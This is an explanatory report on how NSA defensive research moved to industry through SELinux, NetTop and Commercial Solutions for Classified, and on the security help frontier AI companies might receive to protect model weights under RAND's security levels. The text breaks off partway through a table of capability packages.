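# How Defensive Security Research Moves from Intelligence Agencies to Private Industry, and What Frontier AI Companies Could Receive

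## The agencies, their defensive research and the companies that want it

Defensive security research is the study of how to keep intruders out of computers and communications, and how to contain those who get in. Universities and software companies do much of it openly. Intelligence agencies also do it, largely in secret. Unlike most outsiders, they break into foreign systems, so they know from practice what a well-funded attacker can do. Over the past 25 years, some of their defensive work has reached commercial products. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now have a particular reason to want more of it, because foreign states may try to steal what they build.

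### The National Security Agency and the systems it protects

In the United States, most of this work is done by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service within the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025). NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications and breaks into foreign systems, and it protects US systems against the same methods. The protective work dates back to the Second World War, according to the agency's annual cybersecurity review (NSA, 2024). Since 2019 it has had its own Cybersecurity Directorate, which draws on the agency's interception work, its cryptographers and its specialists in finding security flaws.

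*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article by VandeHei (2026), reports that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the NSA's headquarters compound in Fort Meade, Maryland. It describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the leading AI models, that is, to attack them to find their weaknesses.

NSA gives priority in its protective work to national security systems and the defense industrial base. National security systems are the government systems that hold classified information or serve military and intelligence work. NSA's director is their "National Manager", and the office that goes with the title can give orders. In fiscal 2024 it issued eight emergency directives and three binding operational directives. The defense industrial base is a much larger and looser group, made up of the private companies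 that supply the Department of Defense. NSA counts more than 100,000 of them and offers them advice and services. A company that trains AI models belongs to this base only if it supplies the department, and being a target for foreign states does not make its research computers national security systems.

### Four kinds of defensive know-how

Code and designs are the easiest forms of defensive security knowledge to transfer. Once NSA releases a program, anyone can copy it, inspect it and build it into a product without asking the agency again, as happened with SELinux, a set of access controls for the Linux operating system. Requirements, the documents that specify what a secure product must do, are just as easy to copy. But they have no effect until a vendor builds a product that meets them, and vendors need a reason to do that, usually a customer who insists.

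Threat intelligence is knowledge of who is attacking, how they do it and what traces they leave. In 2023, for example, NSA and industry partners identified Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that was hiding in US critical infrastructure by using tools already on the machines it had entered. That May, NSA and its partners published an advisory so that other defenders could look for the same signs. Such intelligence loses value as attackers change their methods. It can also reveal how an agency obtained it, which is a large part of why agencies keep it secret.

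Agencies also have people who are skilled at testing and defending systems. Their skill is more judgement and habit than anything that can be written down, so it passes to others through hiring, training or months of working side by side. An article in NSA's research journal includes lending out scientific staff as trainers and mentors among the forms of technology transfer, alongside patent licensing.

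### The ordinary legal tools, and the case of NetTop

NSA's *TTP Overview* defines technology transfer as the formal process of sharing a federal laboratory's knowledge, facilities or capabilities with public and private partners. The simplest tool is publication, which for software means an open-source release that anyone may use and adapt. NSA's *Types of Technology Transfer* gives the legal basis for two others. Sections 207 to 209 of Title 35 of the US Code allow the agency to license its patents, which gives a company the right to develop an invention commercially. Section 3710 of Title 15 allows it to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which the agency and a partner do research together. NSA had about 200 patented technologies on offer in 2015 (NSA, 2015). Patents are public documents, so they leave out whatever the agency wants to keep secret, and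 a licence adds only permission to use the invention.

NSA's best-documented licence is for NetTop. Two of its inventors, Meushaw and Simard, recount its history in *NetTop Eight Years Later*. In 1999 the agency's advisory board warned that commercial technology without adequate security was taking over the government's most sensitive systems, and gave NSA's researchers one year to find an answer. Analysts then often needed a separate computer for each level of classification. The researchers combined SELinux with software from VMware, then a start-up, that lets one computer run several isolated "virtual machines". A single desktop could then show a Secret network in one window and a Top Secret network in another.

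Two groups of NSA evaluators attacked the prototype, first seven analysts over ten weeks and then fifteen interns over twelve weeks. Some of them expected to find "holes big enough to drive a truck through," but neither group found a fatal flaw. NSA signed a CRADA with VMware, patented the design and registered the name as a trademark. Talks with the federal division of Compaq, which merged into Hewlett-Packard during the negotiations, took almost two years and ended in a licence in November 2002. After two more years of discussions with other firms, NSA granted a second licence to Trusted Computer Solutions, a small supplier of security products to government. That firm also worked with NSA under a CRADA on a successor product, according to LinuxDevices' *Linux thin-client server OS undergoes EAL4 evaluation, pilot testing* (2005), so a company can both hold a licence and do joint research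 with the agency.

Meushaw and Simard had hoped that commercial sales to a mass market would bring down the price for government, but that market never developed. Both licensees sold mainly to defense and intelligence customers and earned much of their money from services, so they had little incentive to make the product cheaper. By 2008 several thousand NetTops were in daily use in the intelligence community, but few were in use elsewhere. The inventors attribute part of the problem to NSA itself, where the business side saw little value in patents, trademarks or licences. It seems that a licence can move a design out of an agency but cannot supply customers for it. The licence also did not include the evaluators, whose skill was a good part of the reason to trust the design.

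### Model weights and why a state would steal them

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have an unusually concentrated asset to protect in their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), framed the current discussion, and the costs it cites show why theft is attractive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the company applies to its customers.

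There is good evidence that rivals want what these models can do. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying US models by distillation. Distillation means sending a model millions of requests and training another model on the answers. The agencies say that the Chinese government likely knew, and that the companies saved a good deal of time and money. The advisory shows a motive for stealing weights but doesn't document a theft, since distillation doesn't involve taking them. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, but the leaks were to the internet at large.

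A state may also have reasons to steal from AI companies besides saving money. VandeHei reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the companies' recent work on the mathematics of encryption and use it to break codes. A stolen model that can do AI research by itself would also speed up the thief's own AI programme.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out what protecting model weights would take. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels by the strongest operation a system should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

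| Level | Operations the system should thwart | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Operations by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
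| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of these institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" the operations in question, while a system at SL5 need only be one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that it "will likely require assistance from the national security community." In its view, off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and several of the protections on its SL5 list did not exist yet.

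The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The call for government help is therefore informed judgement, and RAND, which confined itself to what companies should do, did not specify what that help would be. RAND's verdict has still had influence. Anthropic (2026) quoted it when revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, and said that one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic had an interest in making this point because it was justifying more modest commitments of its own.

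### Newer work on the scheme

RAND's levels remain the common vocabulary in 2026, and later work has mostly added detail to the highest levels. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a joint effort by people at RAND, the security firm Irregular and other organizations, gives the fullest account of the government's role. It estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. It argues that only a government can run secure sites with classified protections, provide counterintelligence against foreign infiltration, or set common rules for competing companies. It also argues that each further layer of security costs the company more, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Irregular sells security testing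 and audits to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for it.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has begun to turn the top level into a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the job with up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This is hard to reconcile with a minimum of five years counted from 2026. The Task Force's answer is to start at once on whatever takes longest, such as buildings and specialized hardware. It is in a hurry because it expects the need to arise when AI companies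 come close to automating their own research, which OpenAI has forecast for 2028. The draft leaves open whether a company can vet its employees well enough without the government. Its contributors include Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of NSA, which is one way an agency's skill reaches industry without a formal programme.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme beyond weights, proposing five matching levels for the methods and design knowledge behind AI models. Even perfect protection of the weights would leave these methods and knowledge exposed, and they are harder to guard. A company can keep weights in a few controlled places, but a valuable method may be in source code, messages and people's heads, and someone can sometimes pass it to an outsider in a brief conversation.

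### Four routes and three limits

NSA's know-how has reached companies by four main routes. The most open is published code. NSA introduced SELinux in 2000, and by 2008 it was a core feature of Red Hat's widely used commercial version of Linux (Jackson, 2008). The second route is product requirements. Under Commercial Solutions for Classified, NSA publishes "capability packages" that specify how to combine layers of commercial products into a system fit for classified data, and government purchasing gives vendors a reason to comply. The third is the Enduring Security Framework, a working group for which NSA acts as secretariat. Government experts meet there with people from technology, communications and defense companies, and classified briefings lead to joint public guidance. The fourth is the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which handles day-to-day exchange and offers free services,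 including threat intelligence, to any company that has a Department of Defense contract or access to the department's non-public information.

Three limits apply to all of these routes. The first is classification. An agency must remove secret sources and methods from a text before people without clearances may read it, and this can also remove useful detail. The second is clearances, because the government must approve both the person and the company before they may receive material that stays classified. The third is the agency's own mission. NSA's protective duties centre on national security systems and defense suppliers, and if it reports a software flaw to the vendor, it may no longer be able to use that flaw against a foreign target. These limits already affect frontier AI companies, which face state-backed attackers but have only limited access to classified intelligence about them,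 as Gekker and colleagues observe.

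## SELinux: research released as open-source code

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a set of access controls for Linux, has spread further than any of NSA's other defensive research. NSA published the code in December 2000, about fifteen years after the idea behind it was first published. SELinux began blocking attacks on Android phones almost thirteen years later.

### What ordinary access control leaves open

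Most operating systems let a file's owner decide who may open it, and every program a user runs gets all of that user's rights. Specialists call this discretionary access control, because access is at the owner's discretion. It keeps honest users out of each other's files well enough, but it does little against a program that an attacker has taken over. That program can read, change or delete anything its user can, and it can loosen the permissions on the user's files so that others can do the same.

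System services are the worst case, as Loscocco and Smalley explained in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* (2001), the main technical description of SELinux. Ordinary systems distinguished only between completely trusted administrators and completely untrusted users. A service that needed one special privilege therefore often ran as "root", the administrator account, which holds every privilege, so a flaw in the service could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

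A careless program can do damage even if nobody has hijacked it. In 2011 the Skype app for Android was storing users' contacts, chat logs and home addresses in files that every other app on the phone could read. *Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (Smalley and Craig, 2013) uses this case to contrast letting each program set permissions with setting them centrally.

Under mandatory access control, an administrator writes one policy for the whole system, and the operating system applies it to every program, including those that run as root. O'Reilly's *SELinux History* traces the idea to a formal model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973, and to US government criteria of the 1980s that required such controls in the higher security classes. These early systems compared a person's clearance with a document's classification and could express little else, so they were poorly suited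 to tasks such as stopping a web server from rewriting the system's own programs. According to *Raising the Bar in Operating System Security* (2009), an article in NSA's research journal, only separate "trusted" products offered mandatory access control before SELinux.

### Labels, rules and the split between deciding and enforcing

SELinux attaches a label to every process (a running program) and to every object a process might use, such as a file, a directory or a network connection. The label has fields for a user, a role, a type and, optionally, a level. SELinux decides what a process may access mainly by type. A process's type is also called its "domain". Smalley's *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android* describes domains and types as equivalence classes, so SELinux treats two files of the same type the same way, whatever their names or owners.

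The rules come from a scheme called Type Enforcement. Each rule names a domain, a type, a class of object and the operations it permits. A rule for a web server might be `allow webserver_t webpage_t:file { read };` (the names are invented). If no rule permits an operation, SELinux refuses it. The operations are narrowly defined. For example, appending to a file and overwriting it are separate permissions, so a program can add to a log without being able to erase it. Deleting a file requires separate permissions for the directory and the file.

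A process can change domain when it starts a new program, but only if the policy allows it. Loscocco and Smalley give the example of insmod, a command that loads new code into the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an administrator runs insmod, the process moves into a domain that is reserved for that program and has the special privilege of loading kernel code. The policy needs six rules for this one command. Loscocco and Smalley admit that such flexibility makes a policy hard to write and verify, and that ordinary users would need ready-made policies.

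SELinux's underlying architecture, Flask, separates access decisions from their enforcement. The security server holds the policy and makes the decisions, and the parts of the kernel that handle files, processes and network connections enforce them. When a process requests access to an object, the enforcing code sends the security server the process's label, the object's label and class, and the requested operation, and the server returns a decision. The enforcing code never interprets the labels, so an administrator can replace the policy, or a developer can change the label format, without changing that code.

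SELinux caches recent decisions, which avoids most of the computing. It also rechecks many permissions at every use, so if the policy changes while a program has a file open, the program's next attempt to read the file can fail. When the policy changed, the 2001 version could not yet withdraw access to file contents that a program had already mapped into its memory.

These checks slow the system very little in practice. Loscocco and Smalley measured slowdowns of up to a third on the smallest operations, such as reading a single byte. But compiling the Linux kernel took 11 minutes 15 seconds with SELinux and 11 minutes 14 seconds without, and a web server's speed did not change significantly.

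### A hijacked web server

Suppose a web server runs as root and has a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong request overwrite part of the program's memory. The attacker wants the shadow password file, where Linux stores users' scrambled passwords. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the current design, in which the attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker sends the overlong request and takes control of the server process. The process keeps its label, `webserver_t`.
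2. The attacker's code asks the kernel to open the password file. The kernel finds the file, checks for errors and applies the ordinary permissions. These raise no objection, because the process belongs to root. On plain Linux the attacker would now have the file.
3. Just before it opens the file, the kernel reaches a "hook", a point in its code where it calls the security module. SELinux takes the label of the process and the label of the file, say `shadow_t`, and looks for a stored decision. If it has none, the security server works one out from the policy.
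4. The policy allows only a few programs, such as the one that logs users in, to read files of that type. It has no such rule for `webserver_t`, so SELinux refuses, and the attacker's code gets an ordinary "permission denied" error.

SELinux keeps the break-in from spreading to the rest of the machine, but it doesn't fix the flaw. The attacker still controls the web server and can do whatever the policy allows a web server to do, which may include reading customers' data.

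*Linux looks to pass government standards* (Lemos, 2002) reports a similar real case. An attacker had used a buffer overflow to take over a company's server. Mark Westerman, a network consultant, installed SELinux's access controls on the server and left the flaw unpatched as a test. When the attacker came back, he could only crash the vulnerable service. This is one consultant's account, given at a trade show, but the outcome is what we would expect from SELinux's design.

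### From LOCK to Linux

Type Enforcement was first developed for LOCK, a secure system, and passed through several research systems before it reached Linux. The early dates below are when the papers were published, so the work began somewhat earlier.

| Stage | Date | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Type Enforcement | 1985 | Boebert and Kain |
| DTMach prototype | 1993 | NSA and Secure Computing Corporation |
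| DTOS prototype | 1995 | NSA and Secure Computing Corporation |
| Flask architecture | 1999 | NSA, Secure Computing Corporation and the University of Utah |
| SELinux prototype | 1999 to December 2000 | NSA, with NAI Labs, Secure Computing Corporation and MITRE |
| Linux Security Modules interface | 2001 to 2002 | Developers at WireX, Intercode, NAI Labs and IBM |
| Merger into the main Linux kernel | August 2003 | NSA, Red Hat and the kernel developers |
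| Android | January 2012 to October 2013 | NSA, Google and Samsung |

Secure Computing Corporation (SCC), a security company under contract to NSA, built two prototypes with the agency on Mach, a small kernel that leaves much of an operating system's work to separate programs. The security server was one of those programs, which is how policy decisions came to be cleanly separated from enforcement. According to NSA's *SELinux Documentation*, the later move to Fluke, a research system at the University of Utah, improved support for policies that change while the system is running. The resulting paper, *The Flask Security Architecture* by Spencer, Smalley and colleagues (1999), has authors from SCC, NSA and Utah.

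Few people outside research used Mach or Fluke. NSA had approached the companies that sold mainstream operating systems, but the companies declined because they doubted customers would pay for extra security. Government Executive's *Defense, NSA move on 'open source' software development* gives this refusal as the reason the agency's researchers turned to Linux, which they could modify without anyone's permission.

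Loscocco (2000), in *Security-enhanced Linux available at NSA site*, announced the release to the kernel developers on 22 December. He said the team chose Linux for its growing success and open development, and he hoped the work would get the "widest possible review". He acknowledged that the prototype ran on one family of processors and that the team had tested it on only one version of Red Hat's Linux. He asked the developers to discuss including such features in a later kernel, not to adopt the prototype as it stood.

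NSA's researchers built the architecture into the main parts of the kernel. NAI Labs, a commercial research group, added further controls and wrote the example policy, drawing partly on earlier work by SCC. SCC and the non-profit MITRE helped with policies for individual applications and with utility programs. In April 2001, NSA gave NAI Labs a $1.2 million contract for two more years of work (Hall 2001, LinuxToday).

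The engineer Stephen Smalley worked on most of these stages. He is listed as an NSA employee on the 1999 Flask paper, as an employee of NAI Labs in 2001 and 2002, and as an NSA employee again in the Android work a decade later. The transfer presumably succeeded partly because of the knowledge he carried from one stage to the next.

### Getting into the kernel

The published code was not yet part of Linux. Anyone who wanted to use it had to modify the kernel, and several rival projects offered their own modifications. NSA presented SELinux at a summit of kernel developers in 2001. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what goes into it, agreed that the kernel needed a general framework for access control. But he did not want to choose between the competing projects, so he asked for an interface that any of them could use.

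Wright and colleagues built it under the name Linux Security Modules. Torvalds had required that changing to another security model involve no more than loading a different module, and that the interface be simple, efficient and small. Wright's team met these requirements by leaving out features. In particular, most hooks are restrictive, meaning that a module can deny an operation the kernel was about to allow but cannot allow one the kernel has already denied.

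SELinux then had to become a module like the others and change how it stored file labels. The prototype kept a number for each file's label in an unused field of one Linux file system, and every other file system would have needed its own modification. Red Hat's *Brief Background and History of SELinux* says this would never have been acceptable in the main kernel. An interim version kept the numbers in an ordinary file, which was slow. The final version uses extended attributes, a standard way of attaching extra information to a file. Red Hat describes much of this preparation as a joint effort by its staff, NSA and the SELinux community.

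Smalley (2003) submitted the finished module on 14 July 2003, after more than two and a half years of rework. A status report by Boissiere (2003) announced 25 days later, on 8 August, that it had been merged into Linux. Three non-commercial versions of Linux, Fedora Core, Debian and Gentoo, adopted SELinux early, while Red Hat and its European competitor SUSE announced plans to support it. NSA had conceded a lot to get SELinux merged, since the new interface worked just as well for its rivals. But if SELinux had remained NSA's own modification of Linux, it would probably have stayed a research project.

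### The patent dispute

SCC's patents on Type Enforcement could have blocked the merger, because NSA had released SELinux under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anyone copy and change a program, but whoever distributes a changed version must publish its source code on the same terms. It also forbids distribution if a patent holder's conditions would prevent recipients from passing the program on freely.

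SCC had at first promised that the Linux community could use Type Enforcement without restriction. Linux Journal's *Secure Computing to Develop Type Enforced Tux* reported that the company, which already used the technology in a firewall, was also interested in a secure Linux to run its products on. In June 2002, LWN's *SELinux and patents* drew attention to the patent problem. SCC's earlier promise disappeared from its website that month, and in July the company issued a "Statement of Assurance" in its place.

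*A 'Statement of Assurance' on SELinux patents*, published by LWN, a news site for Linux developers, criticised the document's terms. SCC promised not to assert its patents against uses of SELinux that complied with the GPL, but it granted no licence. The promise excluded firewalls, encrypted network gateways and "authorization" for applications and devices, which could cover much of what people do with a security system. SCC also kept the right to sell the patents to a buyer who would not be bound by the promise. LWN concluded that SELinux would have a hard time recovering and that the secure Linux of the future might need some other technology.

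In February 2003 Alan Cox, a leading kernel developer with a say in whether to merge SELinux, doubted that the kernel could take in its core until someone had fully resolved the patent question. Loscocco (2003) replied on the developers' mailing list that NSA remained confident it had had the rights it needed to release SELinux under the GPL, but did not explain what those rights were. The code was in the kernel six months later.

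The legal question seems to have faded away, with little sign that anyone settled it. One LWN reader calculated that three of the patents would expire between February 2004 and June 2006, and LWN later described the concern as past. An agency that pays a contractor to develop something it plans to give away would still be wise to get an explicit patent licence first, because a contractor with its own products in the same field has good reason to withhold some rights.

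### Complaints about the licence

When SELinux was released, NSA's *National Security Agency Shares Security Enhancements to LINUX* (2001) quoted a White House official who was delighted with the contribution. By August 2002, the agency's tone had changed. Lemos quotes Dick Schafer, whom he identifies as NSA's deputy director, as saying that the agency had not fully understood the consequences of using the GPL. Schafer said NSA had received many loud complaints, along with a good deal of support, and "we won't be doing anything like that again."

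Critics complained that NSA was giving its research results to the whole world and not just to US companies. Unnamed sources told Lemos that lobbying by Microsoft had helped halt further work. Microsoft would not comment directly on that claim, but said that government should license its research in ways that promote commercial use. According to Government Executive, the company also objected that the GPL undermined commercial use of publicly funded work and that the government was competing with private business.

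This criticism has some merit. A company that sells closed software can't put GPL code into its product without publishing the source of the combined program, so taxpayers had paid for code that some American firms could not use. Foreign companies did benefit, and South Korea's Samsung was the first to sell a phone with SELinux. But the licence doesn't cover the ideas behind the code. NSA and its partners had described Flask in public papers, and developers carried the architecture over to other systems, including Solaris, FreeBSD and Darwin, the core of Apple's operating system. The vendors had also had a chance to use the research in the late 1990s. NetTop, which NSA patented and licensed much as Microsoft recommended, was hardly used outside the intelligence community.

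Schafer's statement did not hold. In March 2003 Loscocco told a conference that NSA was continuing to improve SELinux despite the complaints and was about to submit it to the kernel. He said his team had spent a lot of time educating its managers, who had then taken much of the criticism themselves. Whether such work continues may depend on a few managers who are willing to take criticism for it.

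### Android and the test against real exploits

In January 2012 NSA released SE Android, later renamed SE for Android, as open-source code. Android runs on the Linux kernel but didn't use SELinux at the time. It gave each app its own user account and relied on ordinary permissions to keep the apps apart. This separated apps better than a desktop computer, where all of a user's programs share one account, but it didn't confine the system services that ran as root.

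Smalley and Craig's team had to adapt SELinux for Android, because almost everything above Android's kernel differs from ordinary Linux. SELinux normally changes a process's label when the process starts a new program. Android apps instead start as copies of a single parent process, the "zygote", so the team had to add code that labels each copy. They also added hooks to Binder, the channel through which apps communicate. They tried to extend SELinux's checks to Android's own permission system, but gave up because a request there often passes through several processes and the original caller's label gets lost on the way. A separate set of controls now does that job.

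The Android policy was written from scratch. Fedora's policy tries to give every program on a general-purpose computer only the rights it needs, while the Android policy had a few fixed goals and was meant to go unnoticed by users and app developers. It had 1,251 allow rules and 3 unconfined domains, compared with 96,010 and 61 in Fedora's policy. A reviewer can read all 1,251 rules, though a small policy isn't necessarily a good one.

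The two researchers then tested the system against published attacks. They had written the policy based on how Android normally operates, before reading about any of the attacks, so they could not have tailored the rules to them. Seven of the attacks were root exploits, programs that give an ordinary app or user session full control of the phone.

| Exploit | What it attacks | Result under SE Android |
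|---|---|---|
| GingerBreak | The service that manages storage | Blocked at several points |
| Exploid | The service that manages devices | Blocked in at least two ways |
| Zimperlich | The zygote | Runs as root, but without root's powers |
| RageAgainstTheCage | The debugging service | Runs as root, but without root's powers |
| KillingInTheNameOf | Shared memory | Blocked |
| psneuter | Shared memory | Tampering succeeds, but the attacker remains confined |
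| mempodroid | A flaw in the kernel | Confined at first, then blocked after the authors added rules |

The GingerBreak test was the most thorough. This exploit, which criminals had already built into malware, sends a malformed message to a storage service that runs as root, causing the service to run the attacker's program. SE Android first stopped the exploit from reading information it needed about its target. Smalley and Craig then assumed a cleverer attacker who already had this information, so they permitted that step and tried again. This time the policy stopped the exploit from opening the kind of connection that carries the message. When they permitted that too, the policy stopped the storage service from running the attacker's program. When they permitted that, it stopped the exploit from setting up a permanent root shell, a command line that normally has full control. Once they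 had permitted every step, the attacker got a shell that ran as root but could do no more with it than before.

They also looked at three apps that had left private files open to every other app: Skype, the browser Opera Mobile and the security app Lookout. The policy gives each app's files their own category, so other apps could not read them even if the file permissions allowed it.

These results are strong, but Smalley and Craig were testing their own system, against old exploits whose writers had never had to deal with SELinux. The mempodroid result also depended partly on hindsight. The original policy had no rules for the program that this exploit abuses. That policy kept the attacker confined, but it also stopped the program from helping developers debug their apps. Smalley and Craig then wrote rules for the program and changed the program itself, and only this later version blocked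 the exploit completely.

Later evidence from phones in use supports the same conclusion. Smalley's *Protecting the Android TCB with SELinux* reports that Android 4.4 prevented attackers from exploiting a root flaw that had been in the storage service since 2010. Google did not fix the flaw until version 4.4.3.

Android adopted SELinux much faster than Linux had. NSA released the code on 6 January 2012, and three days later Google invited the agency to submit the work for inclusion in Android. Samsung began collaborating in March and shipped the first phone with SELinux, the Galaxy S4, in April 2013. That phone and Android 4.3 at first ran SELinux in "permissive" mode, which records violations but does not stop them, so engineers could find missing rules before they broke anything. Android 4.4, released on 31 October 2013, was the first version of Google's own Android to enforce the rules.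 It confined only 4 of 47 domains, all four of them services that run as root. By 2014 the development version confined 62 of 65.

Google also made it hard for phone manufacturers to turn off or weaken SELinux. Phones with Android 4.4 or later must run it in enforcing mode, and Google's compatibility tests check for this. The policy also contains "neverallow" rules, and the software will not build if a manufacturer adds a rule that conflicts with one of them.

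### What SELinux does not stop

SELinux cannot prevent anything that its policy allows. If a web server needs to read a customer database, an attacker who controls the server can read it too. The protection SELinux gives therefore depends on how narrowly the rules are written and how the software is built. Android suits it well because it already divides its work among many separate processes. A policy can do little to restrict a single large program that does everything, because the program needs the rights for all of its tasks.

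The other main weakness is the kernel. SELinux runs inside it, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can get past SELinux. SELinux sometimes keeps an attacker from reaching a kernel flaw or makes the flaw useless, as with mempodroid, but Smalley and Craig say it doesn't do this for most kernel flaws. SELinux also can't restrain a hijacked network card or phone radio processor, since such parts may have direct access to memory. Smalley and Craig recommend hardware protections against those threats.

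### Maintenance today and later releases

NSA no longer publishes new SELinux code on its own site, and its download page directs visitors to Linux distributions and the main kernel. As of 2026, developers maintain the module in public along with the rest of Linux, and distributions maintain their own policies. Fedora and Red Hat's commercial Linux enable SELinux by default, and in February 2025 the openSUSE project made it the default for new installations of its Tumbleweed distribution. An advantage of releasing the research as open source is that the work no longer depends on NSA's budget or continued interest.

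NSA has since released other software. In 2019 it published Ghidra, a tool that converts compiled programs into a form analysts can read, which helps them study malware and find flaws. NSA released it under the Apache licence, which, unlike the GPL used for SELinux, lets companies build the code into closed products. This avoids the main complaint of 2002.

### Trusting code from an intelligence agency

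Part of NSA's job is breaking into computers, so people had reason to wonder why it was offering to improve the security of theirs. Webster (2001) relayed an InfoWorld column noting that some Linux and security experts quoted in the press doubted the agency's intentions. McCullagh and Zarate (2002) found it a little odd that NSA was working closely with free-software enthusiasts.

Releasing the code helped because users had to take so little on faith. Anyone could read it, and kernel developers with no ties to NSA did, then made the agency rework it before they would accept it. Programmers from several companies wrote the interface that SELinux plugs into. NSA's example policy was only a starting point, and Samsung customized the Android version for its own phones. The restrictive hooks may also have helped. A module that can mostly only refuse requests is easier to accept from a suspect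 source than one that grants them, because a mistake in its decisions should leave the system about as open as it was before.

None of this proves that SELinux is free of deliberate flaws. Kernel code can do anything on the machine, and a well-made backdoor may look like an ordinary mistake. But a backdoor in code that competitors, foreign governments and hobbyists all read runs a high risk of discovery. It would also have exposed NSA's own NetTop system, which included SELinux.

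It also matters that outsiders could check SELinux's source code. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA promoted as a standard, was also public, but it relied on constants whose origin no outsider could verify. Suspicion of the generator peaked in autumn 2013, just as Google enabled SELinux in Android.

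## Commercial Solutions for Classified: public specifications for layered commercial products

NSA released the SELinux code for free. In a later program, Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), it publishes requirements, and companies write the code and pay for the testing. For example, a government agency that wants to handle classified data on ordinary laptops can buy two different commercial encryption products, combine them as NSA specifies and register the result with NSA. Government buying rules bring these vendors the paying customers that vendors in the 1990s doubted they would find for NSA's access controls.

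### Government-only equipment and the commercial alternative

US agencies have long protected classified communications with "Type 1" equipment, encryption devices that NSA certifies for this use. According to NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2012), the agency used to gather requirements from its customers, then contract a vendor to build a unique product for government use only. This often took four to five years, and commercial phones and computers change a good deal in that time. Many of the devices also came with strict rules on storage, transport and record-keeping.

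With CSfC, NSA wanted to get secure communications to users "in months, not years". NSA says the program is founded on the principle that "properly configured, layered solutions can provide adequate protection" for classified data. An attacker has to defeat both commercial products, so NSA doesn't have to trust either one as much as it trusts a Type 1 device.

Type 1 equipment is still in use. NSA calls CSfC an alternative to it and continues to support customers who have the older devices or needs that only government equipment can meet. The agency says that whether commercial products can replace a TACLANE, a common Type 1 network encryptor, depends on the requirements and on the official who must approve the system. But *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, an NSA briefing by Dunker and Green, cites an agency policy that now makes a layered commercial solution the first option to consider.

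### From product requirements to an approved system

A Protection Profile is a public list of security requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a gateway for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel through a network that its users don't control. People from industry, government and universities develop the profiles together under the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). NSA uses NIAP to run the US part of Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. A laboratory runs the profile's tests on each product, but the manufacturer chooses the internal design.

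The manufacturer then pays an independent laboratory to test its product. The product must comply with the profile exactly, and for some product types CSfC also makes some of the profile's optional requirements mandatory. NIAP reviews the laboratory's results and issues a certificate. NSA says that an evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not take more than 180. NIAP can also recognize evaluations from other countries in the scheme, though these may take longer.

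Before a product can join the CSfC Components List, its manufacturer must also sign an agreement with NSA. Under the agreement, the company must give NSA enough information to judge the risk and must help deal with any flaws, according to NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook*. Open-source software can qualify too, if someone takes responsibility for its evaluation and for keeping it patched. In 2021 the list had 22 product categories, according to ExecutiveGov's *David Ziska*, a short report on the program's deputy director. A product stays on the list for two or three years and then moves to an archive. Agencies that use an archived product must replace it when they next renew their registration or change the system, or sooner if the risk requires it.

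A capability package contains a reference design for a whole system, rules for choosing listed products and instructions for configuring them, but does not name brands. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists five packages and several annexes that supplement them on topics such as key management and monitoring.

| Package | What it is for | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Access | Connecting laptops, tablets and phones to a classified network from outside | 2.8.0, 27 March 2026 |
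| Campus WLAN | Classified Wi-Fi within controlled spaces | 3.2.0, 27 March 2026 |
| Multi-Site Connectivity | Linking networks of the same classification across an untrusted one | 1.3.0, 27 March 2026 |
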